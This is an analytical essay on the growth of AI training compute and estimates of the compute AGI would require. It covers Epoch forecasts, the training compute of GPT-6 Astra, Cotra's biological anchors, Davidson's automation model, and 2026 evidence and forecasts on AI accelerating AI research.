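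Dean's forecast was furthest off on power. He put worldwide AI demand at 15 GW for 2025, but Epoch later estimated that the chips sold by the end of that year needed about 30 GW. He had assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, but even Colossus 2, with much newer chips than average, uses over 1,100.

Dean's allocation of compute is harder to check. He projected that in 2027 the leading developer would use 35% of its chips for experiments, 20% to generate synthetic training data, about 20% each for training runs and outside customers, and 5% to 10% to run AI researchers. He warned that this part of the forecast depends on the rapid progress in the scenario. So far, customers have used a much larger share. Inference took nearly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and demand has grown greatly since.

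The training share also looks high, at least for a single model. If OpenAI averaged 3 million H100-equivalents over 2026 and used them for training a fifth of the time, it would perform about 1.5e28 FLOP of training, equal to 15 runs the size of Astra. Post-training and smaller models may account for some of that, but the chip supply grew on the forecast's schedule and no final run came close to that size.

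### Have the largest runs kept pace?

Astra used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took roughly 2e25 FLOP to train. That is growth of about 3.1-fold a year over three and a half years. At 5-fold a year, a September 2026 model would have used about 5e27 FLOP.

The answer depends heavily on the starting model, however.

| Starting model | Training compute | Growth per year to Astra |
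|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2e25 FLOP | 3.1× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4e25 FLOP | 4.6× |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4e26 FLOP | 1.8× |

GPT-4's training run was much larger than others of its time. The record only about doubled in the 16 months after its release, then rose tenfold in the next seven. Measured growth is therefore slower if the period starts just after a jump than if it starts just before one. Epoch's 2024 forecast used Llama 3.1 as its baseline and assumed fourfold annual growth, and the largest run is now slightly ahead of that path.

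Epoch AI's 5-fold trend is steadier because it follows the top five models at each date instead of a single record. But Epoch AI acknowledges having little data on closed models since early 2025, so the trend mainly describes the years before that.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting more from post-training than from a larger model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6 once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively, and it did. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue that trend. Astra used about that much, a year later.

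Even Astra's size is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has disclosed roughly how many GPUs it used but not for how long. A tracking page, *GPT 6*, puts pre-training at roughly January to July 2026, though OpenAI has not confirmed those dates. If the chips ran for six months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they performed about 3e27 FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 was 4.2-fold a year, still below 5-fold.

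Estimates for other developers are less reliable. When a company publishes neither a model's parameter count nor the amount of training data, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. This works only if the developer uses compute about as efficiently as its rivals.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models take to train. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

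Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts model sizes on the forum LessWrong, replied there that "most" allows for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The company's sentence also led him to revise his own estimates. He had guessed from prices and hardware that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks they took about a quarter of that, probably in 16-bit, on half as many chips.

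Some of the data points behind the 5-fold trend may be too high, because the data include inferred figures for companies that disclose little. A developer can also reach the frontier with a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so competition doesn't force anyone to keep to a particular path of compute growth.

Undisclosed training runs could be larger than the known ones. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of anything the company has released. But a stronger model isn't necessarily larger, and Nesov suspects that even this one owes its strength to better pre-training methods. He expects Anthropic's next big run to use about 1.5e27 FLOP, down from his earlier estimate of 6e27. If that run finishes in mid-2027, it will be slightly below even the 2.5-fold path.

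OpenAI's next run will be a better test of the two growth paths. If the 400,000 GPUs it plans to bring online are the same kind as Astra's, a 120-day run on all of them would perform 4e27 FLOP if each GPU does as much computation as Astra's did, or 8e27 if each does twice as much. By the end of 2027, the 2.5-fold path requires about 3.4e27 FLOP and the 5-fold path about 8.5e27.

### The case for a slowdown

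Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies doing the building. Their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, Bogaart and colleagues report, and has recently grown about 70% a year.

With spending growing 70% a year and chips delivering 1.3 to 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar each year, new computing power grows 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but at their 2025 pace they could do so for only a few more years. After that, 4-fold growth would require total spending to rise about 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $20 trillion in 2030, more than half the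 present output of the United States. Epoch concludes that compute can't keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly accelerates the economy.

Even on the 2.5-fold trend in chip sales, total AI capital spending would reach $8 to $14 trillion a year by 2030 if it had to grow in step with spending on chips.

Lead times make the financing riskier. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Power for larger sites takes longer. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed three to five years for a developer to add new generation on a large scale, and noted that the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build. A developer on the path of 5-fold annual growth has to order a cluster for runs 25 times as large as its current ones if the lead time is two years, and 125 times as large if it is three. It has to commit before it knows whether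 models from runs only 5 times as large will sell.

The supply of AI chips faces a similar limit. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2023, so chip makers could expand production for years by taking wafers from other products. He expected that to end after 2027, when AI chips would be using up to 40% of that capacity. Growth in the number of chips would then fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, but because chips would also become more efficient, new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

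Training runs also can't keep getting longer, and when they stop lengthening, that alone would reduce a 5-fold growth trend to about 3.6-fold. Several constraints could therefore slow growth at around the same time, in 2028 or 2029.

### What could keep runs growing

AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than almost anyone expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, to $105 billion a year. Companies this large rarely double their revenue in a year.

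If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $8.5 trillion by August 2030, which is about what the 2.5-fold trend in chip sales would cost that year. The trend is therefore affordable only if one of the fastest expansions in business history continues for four more years. You and Bye don't treat continued tripling as a reasonable forecast. They point out that ChatGPT's launch raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 and that growth then slowed to threefold. Coding agents may have caused a similar burst in 2026, and another could follow if AI becomes able to do large projects or other kinds of office work.

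Better chips provide more compute per dollar regardless of revenue, but the gains are uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average improvement of 1.49-fold a year therefore comes largely from one generation of chips, and the next may bring a larger or smaller gain.

The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose companies buy 36 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and spend the same amount every year after that. Because each dollar would buy more computing power over time, the stock would grow from 57 million to between 350 and 490 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, before subtracting retired chips. A 2e29 FLOP training run would then need 5% to 7% of the world's chips. The new chips would still require roughly 40 GW of extra power every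 year.

The slowdown argument is mainly about the leading developers' total compute and does not fully account for the share that goes to final training runs. Astra used only about 8% of OpenAI's chips, so if developers shifted more of their chips to final runs, those runs could keep growing at the same pace for a year or two after growth in chip supply slowed.

The 5-fold path looks unlikely because it needs a cluster costing around $1 trillion and 50 GW of power, and the largest runs have not clearly kept up with it even while spending was growing fast. The 2.5-fold path needs so little that a developer who fell short of it would probably have done so by choice, for example because smaller runs with better methods were working well enough. Continued growth at the 3.1-fold rate seen since GPT-4 would reach about 1.3e29 FLOP at the end of 2030, a little short of Epoch's 2e29. A sensible central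 guess is between 1e29 and 2e29, though 5e28 and 4e29 are both quite possible.

Developers may also choose to slow down. Pachocki has proposed limits, and Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but neither proposal sets a ceiling in FLOP. According to Nesov, Anthropic has already delayed one pre-training run until January 2027, and *GPT 6* lists a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning in August 2026. Delays of weeks hardly affect a projection to 2030, but a year-long halt would lower the end point of the 4-fold path from 4e29 to 1e29 FLOP.

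## Estimates of the compute that AGI would require

Nobody has measured how much compute AGI needs, so it is unclear whether a run of 1e29 or 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would be enough. Forecasters have estimated the requirement from the human brain, from the share of work that AI can do, and from how closely models imitate human text. Each estimate assumes the training methods of a particular year and has its own definition of the goal.

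### The speed of a brain

Most estimates begin with the brain because it is the only known example of general intelligence. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the brain would take roughly 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

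Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain. A single H100 reaches about that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the harder question now is how much compute it would take to train such a model, rather than to run it.

### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the compute that AGI would require is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Epoch AI summarises Cotra's target, transformative AI (TAI), as a single model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate the compute needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020.

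The lifetime anchor is the simplest:

1. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP.
2. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, to 1e27, because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading. Babies may also be born with abilities that a model has to learn.
3. She then reduced the probability of low values. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 1e23 FLOP without transforming anything. Cotra ruled out everything below that level and partly discounted levels up to 1e27, on the reasoning that companies would already have paid for such a run if it could produce a transformative model. This raised the median to 1e28.

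The three neural network anchors have most of the weight in her forecast. They use a formula:

C = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. P is the number of parameters, about 3e14. A model with P parameters needs K × P^0.8 training examples, where K is 1,700. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to manage a long project.

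Cotra was more uncertain about H than about any other input, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. With the medium-range median, the model needs about 6.5e14 examples of 32,000 seconds each, or about 660 billion years of experience. At 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, that comes to 2e35 FLOP. Her published median is lower, at 3e34 FLOP. She calculated it by sampling the inputs from wide distributions instead of multiplying central values.

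The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, about 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched for compact instructions for building a brain rather than tuning every connection separately. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon copy this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100.

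For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total computation performed by our ancestors' nervous systems. She assumed that 1e21 animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, at 1e4 FLOP/s. Over 1e16 seconds, or roughly 600 million years, they would have performed 1e41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Lowest median by 2100 |
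|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 3.5 years | 1e26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 3 years | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | 3e30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | 3e31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2 years | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | 1e36 |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% | | |

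Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then divided the remaining probability among the anchors that require less compute. The final estimate is a mixture of the six distributions, each of which spans many orders of magnitude.

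### How better algorithms lower the requirement

The requirement falls as algorithmic efficiency, A, rises:

R(year) = R(2020) / A(year)

Cotra's halving times correspond to efficiency gains of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. She started from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. She said she had spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of the forecast.

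*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) identifies the underestimate of algorithmic progress as the main error in Cotra's forecast. It uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against about 3.6-fold in the forecast. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year rather than the 1.3-fold Cotra had forecast. Her figures for spending and chip prices were much closer.

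The limits in the last column of the table now look too strict as well. Six years of gains at 6-fold a year, the central rate for frontier models, would reduce the requirement about 47,000-fold. Cotra allowed at most a 10,000-fold reduction by 2100 for every anchor except evolution. Even gains of 3-fold a year would reduce the requirement 729-fold over six years, more than she allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

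Those rates come from text prediction and benchmarks and may not apply to everything AGI has to do. The 3-fold estimate also includes the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so that gain can't reduce a requirement based on 2020 methods.

### From some of the work to all of it

In his 2023 model of how quickly AI might take over cognitive work, Tom Davidson assumes that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He based this number on judgement informed by Cotra's anchors, so it shouldn't count as independent support for them.

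Davidson's main addition was a gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation. In his central case, he assumed that an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less effective compute than one able to do all of them. The 20% system would then need 1e32 FLOP.

The gap affects the supply of compute as well as the demand for it, because AI that is partway across can help design chips and find better algorithms, and its earnings can pay for larger training runs. The supply of effective compute then grows faster before anyone has reached the full requirement. Forecasts based on earlier growth rates would therefore underestimate supply, and a forecaster couldn't estimate the requirement and the growth in supply separately.

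### The direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a method that uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much training compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's. If a model could write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from human ones, it could presumably do much of a scientist's intellectual work.

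In a scaling law, the loss falls towards a floor that represents the unpredictability of human text. The gap between the loss and that floor measures how far the model's predictions are from the real patterns in that text. It is also the average evidence per token that a perfect judge has for telling the model's text from human text, so the judge needs a longer passage as the gap shrinks.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study published a curve that can illustrate this. With model size and data in the best proportion, the distance above the floor is about

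1,070 × C^−0.154

At 1e27 FLOP, this is 0.077 units of evidence per token. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 2.3 units, so a perfect judge would need about 30 tokens to reach them.

Real judges are much worse than perfect ones, so Epoch included a slowdown factor for how many times more text a person needs. The result is extremely sensitive to it. Suppose the goal is to keep a judge below 10-to-1 odds for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. On the Chinchilla curve, the model would need:

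| Text a human judge needs, compared with a perfect one | Training compute with 2022 methods |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 8e36 FLOP |
| 50 times as much | 2e32 |
| 100 times as much | 3e30 |

These figures are a worked example, not Epoch's forecast. They require extending the curve far beyond the runs DeepMind used to fit it.

Epoch rightly presented the method as giving an upper bound, because a model might do a job well long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. But the bound isn't certain. Published papers leave out most of the failed attempts and practical work behind them, so a model that imitates papers perfectly may still be unable to do the research. The method also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved models without lowering their loss.

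### Can a brain tell us about an algorithm?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected brain-based estimates altogether in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the compute a brain uses can't be used to estimate the compute AGI will use, because that depends on an algorithm nobody has found yet. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on a similar comparison, of human-level AI by about 2010. Computers reached the speed Moravec had specified, but nobody knew how to program or train them to do what a brain does.

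Yudkowsky also expected new approaches whose effects couldn't be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. The retrospective compares this with flight, since nobody could buy a working aeroplane at any price in 1900 but people could by 1920. However, it finds no such break in AI by 2026. Most progress had come from larger runs and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky's wider prediction that AI would arrive sooner than her forecast implied has held up better than his reason for it.

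Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the criticism. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks. He still finds the estimate useful because it shows when such training would become affordable. If developers could pay for even the most wasteful method, they would have a strong incentive to solve whatever problems remained, and decades to do so.

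This argument defends the high anchors well but the central ones less well, because it addresses how much compute would surely be enough, not how much is likely to be needed. The upper bound also depends on more than compute. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky notes that a developer must find a way to give the model an enormous number of attempts at the right tasks, which may be prohibitively difficult. Cotra herself gives a 10% chance that no anchor is high enough.

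Another objection is that a range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP is too wide to be useful. According to the retrospective, the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast using only the medium-horizon anchor would give nearly the same date. It also argues that effective compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude anyway, so the growth rate matters more than the choice of horizon. That is a reasonable answer for a forecast covering many decades, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular run in 2030 will be large enough, because that could depend on a thousandfold difference in the requirement.

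Cotra's critics correctly identified the model's weak points. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for such inputs instead of distributions, which made the final forecast too confident.

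The retrospective also uses newer evidence to rule out the short-horizon anchor. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours, yet the retrospective doesn't count them as AGI. This argument confuses the length of a task with the length of experience needed for training. Cotra had suggested that models might learn from short examples and then apply the skill to longer work. Today's models learned mostly by predicting one token at a time, so their success at hours-long tasks is some evidence for short horizons.

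### Today's largest run on the same scale

GPT-6 Astra used just under 1e27 FLOP of raw compute. Cotra's medium-horizon median is about 30 million times larger, before adjusting for six years of better methods. Astra's effective compute, meaning the compute needed to match it with 2020 methods, is about 7e29 FLOP if efficiency rose 3-fold a year, 5e31 at 6-fold and 1e33 at 10-fold.

For each estimate, the table shows the required effective compute as a multiple of Astra's. Davidson's figures assume 2022 methods, so they include four years of gains instead of six.

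| Estimate | Gains of 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| Short-horizon anchor | 14× | already passed | already passed |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 1,200× | 80× | 10× |
| Genome anchor | 4,000× | 60× | 3× |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 40,000× | 600× | 30× |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 12 million× | 800,000× | 100,000× |
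| Long-horizon anchor | 140 million× | 2 million× | 100,000× |
| Evolution anchor | 140 billion× | 2 billion× | 100 million× |

At 6-fold gains, the worked example for the direct approach would need from twice to 6 million times Astra's effective compute, depending on how good the judge is.

Assuming 10-fold rather than 3-fold gains changes Astra's position on Cotra's scale by a factor of more than 1,000. The uncertainty about past algorithmic progress is therefore about as large as the gap between two neighbouring neural network anchors. Scale-dependent improvements add to this uncertainty, since a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 at 1e27 FLOP might cut it by more or less at 1e34.

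The low end of Cotra's distribution can now be tested. She discounted levels of compute that companies had already tried without producing a transformative model. If Astra isn't transformative, the same reasoning counts against the lifetime anchor and, at 6-fold gains, much of the short-horizon anchor. But Astra came out only in September 2026, and even a very capable model would take time to change the economy, so the update should be weaker than the one Cotra made for AlphaStar, which could only play a game.

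If current AI can already do a fifth of cognitive work, Davidson's estimate of 1e32 FLOP for partial automation was probably too high, and his estimate for full automation may be too. Whether current AI can do that much depends on whether "can do" means producing a good result in a trial or replacing a worker reliably.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some industry leaders think the requirement has already been met. After Astra's release, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). This was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, so Huang has a financial interest in the claim.

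OpenAI was more guarded than its president, Greg Brockman, about whether Astra is AGI. The company isn't officially calling it AGI, according to Android Authority. Five days after the launch, Friar called Astra the world's most intelligent model and "a major step forward in AI capability". At the launch, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said that AGI came gradually and not in the single big moment he had once predicted.

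Whether they are right depends largely on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to a system that can do "most" economically valuable work. Forlini gives this older definition as all such work, done at least as well as people do it, which is a much higher bar. In Davidson's model, doing all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them. Cotra's definition concerns effects on the world, so a model could match people on every test and still not qualify if companies were slow to use it.

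Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. At launch, Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the standard set-up. With a more elaborate set of tools, the same model scored 99.9%. The extra tools took no additional training compute, so even a precise definition of AGI wouldn't give a single FLOP requirement unless it also specified the tools and the compute available when the model is used.

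If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, the evidence from Astra's launch doesn't establish that AGI has arrived. Astra had strong results in software, mathematics and computer use, which make up a large part of that work, but Axios noted that its reliability on such tasks in the real world remained to be seen. If later experience shows that Astra meets the definition, the compute required with 2026 methods was at most about 1e27 FLOP, and most of Cotra's distribution was too high.

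## What compute projections say about when AGI arrives

Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, but a common argument uses compute growth to estimate when it will arrive:

1. AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows.
2. Effective compute is growing unusually fast and will probably keep doing so until about 2030.
3. Growth then slows, because spending, power and chip production can't keep expanding at the same rate.
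4. AGI is therefore most likely to arrive before the slowdown, or else much later.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, attributes the long tail of late dates in its forecasts partly to slower growth in compute and human labour in later years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) likewise expected this slowdown to delay AI progress, before accounting for any help from AI with the research.

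As a rough calculation, suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute, within the range AGI might require, is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and covers about six tenfold steps between Astra's release and the end of 2030. The next six steps would be just as likely to produce AGI, but they would take about 11 years, until 2042, if compute then grows 1.7-fold a year, the rate Dean expected for new computing power after 2027, and efficiency grows 2-fold.

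Slower growth in effective compute lowers the chance of AGI arriving in each later year, but it doesn't rule out the early 2030s. If AGI needed only ten times the effective compute available at the end of 2030, it would arrive less than two years later even at the slower growth rate.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to contradict the first step of the argument. GPT-4.5, released in February, was larger than OpenAI's earlier models but disappointed many users. Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 150 on Epoch's capability index, compared with GPT-4.5's 137. At the average slope from the Llama families, gaining those 13 points would take roughly 13 times as much training compute.

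According to Transformer, OpenAI held off on larger training runs because it was short of chips and could improve its models with less compute through reasoning. Some commentators had concluded instead that larger runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote that pre-training would scale up again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

OpenAI's return to larger runs with Astra fits McGrew's view, and it came a year before You had expected a run of that size. But Astra benefited from another year of improvements in methods, so its success doesn't show how much its size contributed.

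### Capability from reasoning

Reasoning models improve in two ways. Reinforcement learning teaches the model habits such as breaking a problem into parts, checking its work and starting again after a mistake. When someone uses the model, it writes many such steps before it answers, which lets it use more computation on harder questions.

Training compute figures leave out the computation used to generate answers, and often reinforcement learning too, so a developer can raise capability a great deal while the published FLOP figure stays the same or falls. Developers can also spend far more on each task than their customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much.

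Part of the gain can't be repeated, because post-training began with so little compute that developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. In 2025 Epoch's researchers thought this growth could continue for little more than a year, and the cost of post-training was already becoming comparable to that of pre-training. Longer reasoning also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. The first step of the argument therefore holds better for a developer's total compute than for the size of its largest run, and a slowdown in total compute would eventually limit reasoning too.

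### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress: its general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a coding test called WeirdML V2, and the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

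Epoch tested eight curves on each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. For three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made an immediate jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

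WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The test is good evidence that progress accelerated in these fields, and the timing suggests that the cause was a change in method rather than faster growth in pre-training compute. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because several accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well as the two straight lines, and these curves would diverge widely within a few years.

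### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model connects the two:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experiment compute)

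Growth here means the increase in each quantity's logarithm. γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to research. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute lets an AI complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves growth in the time horizon.

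They checked the relationship on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained by nearly the same method. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Because they had only two families, they call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

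Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

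The data also gave weak evidence that each increase in compute helps less as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

The dates are less certain than the direction of the effect, partly because time horizons vary widely by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. At one doubling every seven months, that difference equals about two and a half years of progress. A forecast for "month-long tasks" therefore depends heavily on which tasks it covers.

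### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the main limit on research, which rules out rapid progress from automating research without adding compute. If AI systems can do the research, better methods could produce better AI systems, which would find still better methods on the same chips.

This feedback may accelerate or die out. Davidson describes the usual test, which again uses r, estimated as growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research inputs. If r is above 1, efficiency grows faster than the research effort that produced it, which allows even more AI research, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress slows.

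Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI, with about two-thirds of that coming from labour and the rest from experiment compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, only the labour part would remain, and r would fall to about 0.64. On these rough figures, the feedback would die out. This assumes that better algorithms only increase the number of AI researchers. If each researcher also became better at choosing experiments, r could still exceed 1.

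METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far on the actual speed-up. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their central estimate was that capabilities had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

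The figures are less reliable than they look. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if overall progress doubles, researchers' work must speed up by much more. Effective compute also depends on the size of training runs, so if these keep growing at their old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to efficiency, this would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest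 ideas are found first. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%.

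They mainly forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give somewhat different dates:

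| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the project's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |

Their forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028. The methods in the table confirm each other less than they seem to, because several rely on the same year of data from one company.

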